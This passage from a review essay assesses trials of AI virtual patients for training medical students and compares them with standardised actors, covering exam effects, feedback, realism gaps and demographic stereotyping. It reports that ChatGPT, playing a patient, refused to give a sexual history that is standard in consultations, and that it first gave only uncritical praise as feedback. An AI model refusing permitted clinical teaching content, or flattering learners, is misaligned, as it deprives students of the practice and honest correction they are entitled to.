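Motivation is the obvious missing factor. He and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could overturn their result at a Γ (gamma) of 1.21. This means that if greater motivation made one student's odds of volunteering 1.21 times those of a matched student, and motivation also strongly affected marks, that alone could make the result non-significant. A difference of that size between students who sign up for extra practice and students who don't is plausible.

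Nine students had volunteered but hardly practised, and the main analysis counted them as controls. In a second analysis, He and colleagues counted them as volunteers and matched everyone again, and the gap grew to 5.27 marks. They suggest that motivation therefore did not inflate the effect, because the nine were presumably less motivated. But if practice raised marks, adding students who had barely practised should have reduced the gap. The larger gap could equally mean that volunteers do better whether or not they practise, or it could reflect the different set of pairs.

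Volunteers completed about six valid sessions on average, and once the researchers allowed for starting scores, total practice time also had almost no relation to the final mark (r = 0.08). This doesn't prove that practice is useless, since students who find history taking hard may practise more, but a clear link between more practice and higher marks would have been better evidence that it helps.

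The exam was also an imprecise measure. Each student did one of four stations, and students who drew the heart disease case scored about 16 marks lower than those who drew pneumonia, a gap four times the apparent effect of the AI practice.

### Whether weak students gain more

He et al. hypothesise that AI practice may work only above a "cognitive threshold". Students who already know why a question matters can learn from being told they missed it, while weaker students may just memorise a longer list. In the matched sample, the AI group led by 5.9 marks among students with high starting scores and by about three marks among the rest, but a direct test found no significant evidence that the benefit depended on starting score (P = .63).

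An Australian pilot, *Enhancing objective structured clinical examination performance through an artificial intelligence virtual patient* (Chan, Marjot and colleagues, 2026), gave final-year students at the University of New South Wales nine spoken emergency cases, with an OSCE before and after. The median mark of 43 volunteers rose from 63 to 70, but the increase was not statistically significant. Among eight other students, whom a senior doctor had identified as needing extra support, it rose from 37 to 67 (P = .03).

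The 30-mark rise is large, but the study had no control group, so it can't show whether the AI patient caused it. The eight students were in the middle of an emergency and critical care term, had just sat a practice OSCE and knew that their teachers were worried about them, and any of these could have raised their marks. A school might reasonably offer AI practice to struggling students, but these two studies don't show whether those students will gain more or less than others.

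### The same patients with and without feedback

Borg, Schiött and colleagues (2026), at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, came closest to isolating the effect of one component, AI-written feedback. In *AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance*, 115 students worked through the same nine rheumatology cases, including five interviews with the team's talking robot. Consultants led a seminar on every case. The only planned difference was that 61 of the students also received about a page of AI-written comments after each robot interview.

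Immediately afterwards, each student spent eight minutes with a human playing a patient with inflammatory arthritis of the spine. The feedback group scored an average of 7.39 out of 10, compared with 6.68 for the other group (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.35 to 1.06). The pass mark was 6, and 59 of 61 students in the feedback group passed, compared with 43 of 54 in the other group.

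Most of the gain, 0.43 of the 0.70 points, came from general history taking, which covers subjects such as past illnesses, medicines, allergies and family history. Scores on questions specific to rheumatology did not improve (1.13 against 1.15 out of 1.5). This pattern makes sense because a computer can easily detect that a student forgot to ask about allergies, and the student can correct this in the next case, whatever the illness.

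In an earlier check, the marking step behind the feedback agreed with consultants on 81.8% of judgements (kappa 0.68). Feedback that is sometimes wrong can apparently still improve a student's habits, at least when an expert also discusses the case.

The study was not randomised. Whether a group of students got feedback depended on their hospital and the week of their placement. Students also worked in pairs or threes, so their results were not independent. The analysis did not allow for this, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow. Two engineers from the research team played the patient in the exam. The consultants who gave the marks did not know who had received feedback, but the engineers could have made one group's interviews easier if they knew. Students took the exam in Swedish, within hours of practising in English.

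The smaller trial by Brügge and colleagues also found a benefit from feedback. Both studies suggest that an AI patient is much less useful without feedback, but neither shows whether AI feedback is better than a teacher's comments.

### Practising difficult conversations

The exams so far mostly give marks for asking the right questions. A trial at the University of Rochester in the United States tested a harder skill, talking to a patient with advanced cancer. Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, randomly assigned 51 health care students and practising clinicians to spend 30 minutes either with SOPHIE, an animated AI patient, or reading about the same skills. SOPHIE portrays a 60-year-old woman with incurable lung cancer, and the software comments on how well the user responds to emotion, explains the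 prognosis and finds out what the patient wants.

Participants talked to a standardised patient (SP) by video before and after the training. The SP and four other raters scored each conversation. The four other raters did not know the participant's group or which conversation came first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the SOPHIE group improved from 0.52 to 0.67 and the reading group from 0.59 to 0.65. The SOPHIE group's extra improvement of 0.09 was statistically significant (P = .001).

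However, the two groups finished almost level. The SOPHIE group started 0.07 lower by chance, and most of its extra improvement was catching up. People who happen to do badly on a first test tend to do better on the second even if they learn nothing. Comparing final scores after adjusting for starting scores would normally put the benefit between 0.02, the gap at the end, and 0.09, the difference in improvement. Both groups finished at 0.65 on showing empathy.

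The trial is still one of the better designed in this field. Both groups had equal time, the raters were blind, and the test involved people, not the software. But it shows at most that half an hour of interactive practice with comments beats half an hour of reading on a test taken the same day. Most communication teachers would have expected the same from practice with human SPs. Participants rated the comments 4.7 out of 5 and the patient's realism only 3.4.

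The Foggia study, which compared AI patients with role-play, measured students' confidence rather than their skill. The AI group still reported more confidence after Merla adjusted for previous experience with AI, but the questionnaire was an unvalidated Italian translation.

### The meta-analysis of May 2026

Lai, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, reviewed 66 randomised trials of all kinds of AI teaching, with 4,911 participants, and pooled results from 60 of them. They found only one trial, with 56 students, that measured the effect of a language-model patient on clinical skills. The result favoured the AI patient by 2.53 standard deviations, but they rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

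An effect that large is suspicious, because it would mean that the average student in the AI group did better than about 99% of the control group. The Stockholm gap and the matched gap at Xiangya were much smaller, at 0.74 and 0.52 standard deviations, and both of those studies had weaknesses that could exaggerate the benefit.

Adding more trials did not make the picture clearer. Three trials combined an AI patient with an AI tutor, and their pooled effect was 1.82, but the confidence interval (−3.63 to 7.27) was wide enough to include both serious harm and a very large benefit. Another trial, of a tool that also generated teaching material, found no benefit (−0.11, with 88 students). Surprisingly, the best-rated evidence for any patient simulator was for an older, scripted one. It came from a single trial of 79 students, which found an effect of 2.03 with moderate certainty.

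Lai and colleagues searched up to 26 January 2026, too early to include the trials from Vietnam, Hefei and Rochester. They also did not include the Montpellier trial, although it came out in July 2025 and had more than four times as many students as the one trial they found. Including it would probably have lowered their estimate sharply.

The reviewers sorted outcomes into four levels: students' reactions, what they learn, how they behave in real practice and what happens to patients. None of the 66 trials measured either of the last two.

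### Practice, feedback and the patient

The table puts the main results on a common scale by expressing each gap as a percentage of full marks.

| Study | What the comparison group did | How students were allocated | Gap in favour of the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavigne and colleagues | Usual preparation | At random | 3.5% (medians) |
| He and colleagues | Usual teaching | Volunteers, then matching | 4.0% |
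| Dang and colleagues | Practice with SPs | At random, by class | 2% before adjustment, 4.8% after |
| Huang and colleagues | Role-play | At random | 3.8% |
| Borg and colleagues | The same AI patients without AI feedback | By hospital and week | 7.0% |
| Haut and colleagues | Reading | At random | 2% at the end, 9% in improvement |

The exams differ too much to rank the studies by these percentages, but the percentages help to separate three possible causes. One is extra practice. The AI groups got more of it in Montpellier and Changsha, where the AI was added to normal teaching, and in Hefei, where they covered twice as many cases in the same hours. A school could get some of this benefit from any method that lets students interview more patients.

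The evidence is clearest for feedback, because the Stockholm team held the patients and the number of cases constant. The gap between its groups was at least as large as the gaps in most of the studies that added a whole AI system. Feedback might therefore explain most of the gains in the other studies, since every other AI group in the table also received automated comments.

There is almost no evidence on how much the AI patient itself contributes to exam results. The Vietnamese trial is the only one in the table that compared AI patients with trained SPs, and its AI platform also gave immediate feedback. To measure the patient's contribution, a trial would have to give both groups the same practice and feedback. The existing results don't show that an AI patient must be as good as an SP to be useful. It may be enough that the AI patient is available and that something useful, such as feedback,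 follows the interview.

### The worry about over-reliance

A common objection is that students will come to depend on the software. The system in Hefei has a novice mode that suggests what to ask next during the interview. A student who always practises with such hints may do well on screen but freeze in front of a real patient. Based on research into companion chatbots, He and colleagues suggest that students who practise unsupervised may also get used to speaking dismissively to a patient who can't be hurt.

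The exam results are some evidence against the first of these worries. In all the studies in the table, students took the final test without the software's help, either in conversation with a human or at a station marked by teaching staff, and the AI groups did at least as well as the others. If a few weeks of AI practice had made students dependent on it, their marks should have been lower.

These results are less reassuring about students who use AI for years. In most of these studies the AI patient was an addition to normal teaching, so students still met standardised patients, real patients or teachers who could correct bad habits. Only the Vietnamese trial comes close to testing what happens when a school replaces those meetings with software. Students' own opinions won't settle the matter, because someone who depends on a tool may feel very confident while using it. Yet some of the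 research still relies on them. The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses two recent studies of AI in medical students' learning, one of which follows students over time using self-reported outcomes.

A better test would examine the students again months after they stop using the software. Only five of the 66 trials in Lai and colleagues' review measured outcomes after a delay, and the longest delay was three months.

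## How both kinds of simulated patient differ from real patients

None of the exam results so far come from real patients, and Yanagita notes that the Chiba trial did not measure performance with them either. Schools ultimately want to know how their students will treat sick people, whom SPs only imitate.

### The steps between a real patient and an AI patient

A simulated case usually begins with an illness that a clinician has seen. A writer turns it into a case file, and an SP or a language model plays the patient described in it. Researchers judge the AI patient against the file or a human performance.

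| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the case file | The writer simplifies the illness | A patient with one disease and a complete history |
| An SP performs the file | The SP forgets, adds or underacts something | A patient with Parkinson's disease but no visible tremor |
| A model performs the file | The model contradicts, omits or invents facts | Ferdinand Wunderlich drinking 10 to 12 litres a week |
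| Researchers compare the model with a human | The human is a poor standard | Untrained volunteers typing their answers |
| The student moves on to real patients | The student behaves differently with them | More fear, or more care |

An error that the SP and the AI patient share will not show up when researchers compare them. Suppose that one real patient in three mentions being afraid of cancer, while the SP and the AI patient both follow a case file in which the patient always mentions it. Researchers would find no difference between the two, although both would mention the fear three times as often as real patients do.

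Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues explain that researchers use acted conversations partly because privacy rules make real ones hard to obtain. They accept that acted dialogue is an imperfect standard. Yet they write in the abstract of their earlier paper that people struggled to distinguish GPT-4o's answers from those of "real patients", although the human answers came from resident doctors playing patients.

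### How accurately SPs portray a case

For *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (2014), Baig, Beran and colleagues filmed four stations of an exam for doctors who had trained abroad and wanted to work in Alberta, Canada. The exam had 142 candidates and ran in parallel circuits, so different SPs played the same case. Two family physicians watched six encounters per SP and compared the performance with the SP's instructions. A third physician settled disagreements.

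The SPs differed from one another most in their facial expressions. One station concerned a woman worried about her father's memory. All four SPs cried once or twice during silences in every encounter. But when they answered questions about the father's memory, one never had a suitable expression and two always did.

Portrayals of a woman with an ectopic pregnancy, a dangerous pregnancy outside the womb, varied even more. Six SPs played her, four coached by one trainer and two by another. The table shows in how many of six encounters each SP clearly did what the first column describes.

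| | SP A | SP B | SP C | SP D | SP E | SP F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked pale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Had a suitable expression during the history | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Screamed when the candidate released pressure on the abdomen | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Had a swollen-looking abdomen | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Volunteered details of the main complaint (a fault) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
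| Volunteered the gynaecological history (a fault) | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The gynaecological history contains some of the best clues to an ectopic pregnancy, and the SPs volunteered it in 20 of the 36 encounters, so language models are not the only simulated patients that over-disclose. SP C acted the physical signs best but also volunteered the most information. Some of the zeros may be due to the filming, which did not always show the SP clearly.

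These counts are more useful than the paper's overall accuracy scores, which treat every "yes" as accurate, even a "yes" for volunteering information. SP C has the highest overall score for this case, 72%, but 12 of the 43 points in that score came from telling candidates things they had not asked about.

The human reference in the EasyMED benchmark came from textbook dialogues, so it probably contains few lapses of this kind. An AI patient that scores just below it might therefore lapse about as often as a live SP, or less often.

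Baig and colleagues also summarise older work by Tamblyn and colleagues, who studied SPs at a Canadian and an American university. The SPs' accuracy was 93.4% overall, 93.5% for history information and 79.4% for physical findings. Accuracy was lowest at the start of the day, improved by the fourth to sixth session and then declined. Baig and colleagues found no such effect.

The figure for history is close to the 94.15% of test questions that AIPatient answered correctly. The first is a percentage of case features rather than answers, so the similarity does not mean that the software is as accurate as an SP, but trained humans clearly make mistakes too.

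In focus groups for *The utilization of simulated patients for teaching and learning*, pharmacy students and graduates complained that two SPs playing the same role could act it differently or give different information. One student recalled a Parkinson's station where half of the group saw an SP with an obvious tremor, while the other half saw one with a very low voice and no proper tremor and could not tell what the illness was.

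### Covert SPs and nervous students

Sending an SP into a clinic unannounced is a harder test of realism. If the doctor does not notice, the performance was at least believable in ordinary practice. But a doctor who expects a covert visit may suspect real patients too, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. An SP can also pass unnoticed more easily with a headache than with an illness that shows on examination.

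*Clinical Recognition, Safe Triage, and Pharmacovigilance Reporting Readiness* shows how much preparation covert visits take. Six research assistants posed as patients in Jordanian pharmacies to test how staff handled suspected serious drug reactions. Each had eight hours of training, which covered how to handle unexpected questions and what to do if a pharmacist saw through the act. They rehearsed until they gave all the required information in the permitted order and withheld the hidden information. After 36 filmed practice encounters, each made 64 visits.

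In the practice encounters, two raters scored the same visit similarly, with agreement of 88.9% to 97.2% per item. This makes the scores dependable, but it doesn't show that pharmacists took the visitors for real patients. The training also made the SPs more orderly than real customers, who do not give every necessary fact in a permitted order.

Researchers could test an AI patient in a similar way by having it phone a clinic whose doctors had agreed in advance to such calls.

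Students may also behave differently with simulated patients than with real ones. *Student self-reported communication skills, knowledge and confidence* lists less fear than with a "real" patient as a benefit of SPs. Students seem to feel even less pressure with an AI patient. Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing ChatGPT's Capability as a New Age Standardized Patient*, interviewed students at the American University of Antigua, some of whom felt anxious up to a day before meeting an SP. One student was less anxious with ChatGPT because "it's a computer, it's not real".

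Hodges, cited by Baig and colleagues, argues that the exam situation itself strongly changes how candidates behave. An OSCE mark with an SP is therefore an imperfect guide to how the same student will treat patients outside an exam.

Patients also behave differently when nothing is at stake. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), a study in which online participants acted out scenarios with AI systems as the health adviser, lists motives that acting leaves out, such as wanting the doctor's approval, trying to be a "good patient" or needing to keep a working relationship. These are common reasons for real patients to hide missed tablets or heavy drinking, whereas an SP or an AI patient hides such things only if the case file says to.

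### What happens when researchers compare simulated people with real ones

No published study seems to compare AI training patients with recordings of real consultations on any scale. The closest is the Chinese gastroenterology study by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in which a minority of the reference cases came from real patients. Researchers in other fields have made such comparisons more often, because customer service conversations are easier to study than medical ones.

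In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), language models played customers who needed help from an AI agent, and people did the same tasks. The simulated customers talked more, were uniformly polite and tended to give all the relevant information at the start. As a customer, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate. The agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

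The differences between simulated and real people varied between studies. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated and human users used roughly the same number of words per turn, but the simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, against 9.8% for humans, and used polite expressions such as "please" in 39.2%, against 19.9%. Instructing the simulated users to be less polite reduced some of the resulting errors.

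If a student doctor is in the position of the agent, an AI patient who volunteers everything and never loses patience will make the student look better than a real patient would. The most relevant medical evidence suggests the same, although it comes from a test of AI advisers, not student doctors. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave each person one or two of ten medical scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

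Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenarios directly. Participants who consulted the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times the odds of these participants.

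Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with language models and ran 300 conversations. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, compared with fewer than 44.2% of the people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and adviser, the ten simulated users all chose the right action or all chose the wrong one. People given the same scenario varied far more.

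The simulated results were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. With perfect prediction, the human score would rise by one point for each point on the simulated score. For the choice of action, it rose by 0.33 points with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. These figures are low partly because the simulated scores were all-or-nothing, while human averages could not vary as sharply between 0% and 100%. That can't explain the results for naming conditions, where there was no positive relationship (−0.01, −0.17 and −0.01).

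The participants were healthy people who received £2.25 each, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the study leaves out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. Some participants may have left out a symptom because they had skimmed the scenario, whereas sick people feel their symptoms. The study shows that simulated users can fail to predict what untrained people do in the same role-play, and those people also differ from real patients. The models date from 2024, and better ones may imitate people more closely, but this would need to be tested against people.

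### Bodies, silences and untidy histories

An AI patient has no body. An SP can limp, wince or scream when a candidate presses on the abdomen, although the SPs in Alberta did so unreliably, and no actor can produce a heart murmur on demand. Some newer AI systems report the result of an examination when the student asks for it. The student then practises choosing the examination, but not carrying it out or deciding whether a faint sound is a murmur.

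Text also removes anything the student would see or hear. One of the students in Antigua pointed out that an SP in pain doesn't have to explain where it hurts. Cross and colleagues used a voice extension for ChatGPT, but it helped little because the voice kept "the same tone, even if it was saying something sad". Students also had no reason to practise leaning towards a patient to show interest, because it had no effect on ChatGPT.

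Silence is hard to simulate. A typed AI patient answers only when the student sends a message, so a student who waits quietly gets no response. With an SP, waiting can be the right choice, as in the Alberta station where the worried daughter cried during pauses. A voice system has to detect whether a pause means the student has finished speaking, and it may speak during a silence that a good interviewer would leave open.

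Real patients' accounts are also less orderly. Bean and colleagues read 30 of their participants' conversations in detail. In 16, the first message gave only part of the relevant information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant deliberately held information back to test the model's suggestions. An AI patient usually reveals too much too soon, and even one that doesn't will answer each question clearly. SPs' accounts are also somewhat orderly because trainers coach them to give the right answer to the right question.

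*Beyond Prompt* (2026) describes an attempt to simulate patients with cognitive impairment, whose accounts may be confused or incomplete, by steering the model instead of only giving it instructions. In the test, GPT-5 played a therapist and asked two questions about each of five mental abilities. Human reviewers checked a sample of 100 conversations per method, half of them with human therapists. This kind of test can show whether the intended deficit appears, but checking whether the simulated patient sounds like someone with dementia requires recordings of people who have it.

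Most case files also describe one illness at a time. All four of the Alberta cases had a single diagnosis. In Bean and colleagues' study, the scenario about a student with a headache says that he has no long-term conditions and no family history of any. Such cases are simpler to mark, but a real older patient who is breathless may have diabetes, heart failure and arthritis, and the medical student must work out which of these, or which tablet, is the cause. The Chengdu software makes the same simplification, because its instructions say that the patient has no disease beyond those in the record. A case writer could include several illnesses for either kind of simulated patient, but would need a longer file and a more complex marking scheme.

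Low health literacy, or difficulty understanding medical information, poses a different problem. An SP with little medical training doesn't know what some technical words mean, whereas a language model can interpret them and has to act as if it couldn't. Its replies can use simple words and still reflect a full understanding of the doctor's explanation. This may help explain why the simulated users in Bean and colleagues' study named relevant conditions far more often than people did.

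*Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* uses a design that could measure the problem. Researchers gave the same four hospital discharge summaries and ten questions to an online panel and to models with matching demographic descriptions. However, the instructions told the panel members to imagine that they were patients, so they were simulating patients too.

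### Questions an AI patient will not answer

Some of the gaps come from the way companies train their models. In the Antigua study, nine students who had all met SPs before each interviewed ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, about Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness of one side of the face. Six staff had refined the prompt through repeated trials. Staff interviewed the students before and afterwards with 15 open questions.

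When a student asked about sexual history, ChatGPT did not give one. Cross and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of usefulness caused by training a model to avoid offensive output. They point out that the question is standard in a medical consultation. The answer can matter in this case because HIV infection occasionally causes facial weakness.

Another possible explanation is that the case did not include the information. The student said that ChatGPT was "not able to give information", and in Chengdu it gave roughly the same reply when the record did not cover a question. A school could fix a missing fact by adding a sentence to the case, but a refusal that comes from the model's training may persist whatever the file says. Asking the same question with and without the information in the prompt would show which of the two caused the reply.

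The gap matters because students already avoid asking about sex. In *Understanding Sexual Complaints and History Taking*, 101 medical students interviewed an SP with pain during sex and asked, on average, 3.9 of 13 questions about sexual history. An AI patient that declines to answer such questions would confirm their sense that asking is improper.

Softened behaviour is harder to notice than a refusal. Models portrayed distrustful and impatient patients poorly in the PatientSim study, perhaps for the same reason. The software in Antigua also gave only positive feedback at first, and Cross and colleagues had to revise the prompt several times before it suggested any improvements. A student who is curt with such a patient might get no angry reply and no criticism afterwards.

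Not all AI patients refuse in this way. Those in a September 2026 audit answered questions about sexual behaviour in detail, but their answers had a different fault.

### Stereotyped patients

*AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the audit, a preprint on medRxiv. The AI patients were candidates for pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medication that prevents HIV infection. The researchers varied six demographic factors in every combination to make 216 types of patient, then ran 20 conversations with fixed questions for each type, 4,320 in total.

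Anal sex appeared in 100% of the gay men's cases, 83% of the bisexual men's and 3% of the heterosexual men's. Some difference between these groups is realistic, but real groups are never so uniform. A student practising on these patients could guess the answer for gay and heterosexual men without asking and almost always be right. The student would learn to judge risk from a patient's identity instead of asking about behaviour, and could overlook a heterosexual man who needs PrEP.

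Together, the six factors explained 32% of the variation in the patients' overall sexual risk. The patient's education also closely predicted their socioeconomic status (an adjusted R² of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect prediction). Education and socioeconomic status are also linked in real life, so that figure alone does not prove a stereotype. Survey data on real people would be needed to show how much the model exaggerated the link.

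The design also separated bias in the written case from bias in the live conversation. Demographics predicted five of nine improvised answers when the model both wrote and performed the case, and two with control cases. The control cases probably held the script constant. If so, a school that writes its own case files would remove much of the bias but not all of it.

Bias in the scripts and bias in the role-play can also offset each other. The model wrote scripts in which women drank more alcohol, then played them as drinking less, so the final conversations looked unbiased despite both errors. The audit covered a single clinical scenario, and the stereotypes may be weaker or stronger for other illnesses.

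*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compares simulated people with survey data, though it uses questionnaires instead of interviews. Four models answered as members of 120 demographic groups, giving 28,800 responses. One questionnaire was the PHQ-8, which scores depression from 0 to 24, and a score of 10 or more is usually taken as a sign of depression. In every group with comparable data from a national American health survey, the simulated people scored 2.8 to 5.5 points higher than the real respondents.

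An excess of that size could make someone with mild symptoms count as a probable case of depression. Clinicians who interviewed AI patients with set levels of depression also found them more severely ill than intended. Students who practise mainly on such patients may come to expect obvious distress and miss subtler distress.

Demographic identity accounted for 70.3% of the variation in the average answers, and the choice of model for only 1.5%. But the models applied the identities differently, so they did not all exaggerate the same groups. A school that checks its cases for stereotypes with one model would have to recheck them after switching models.
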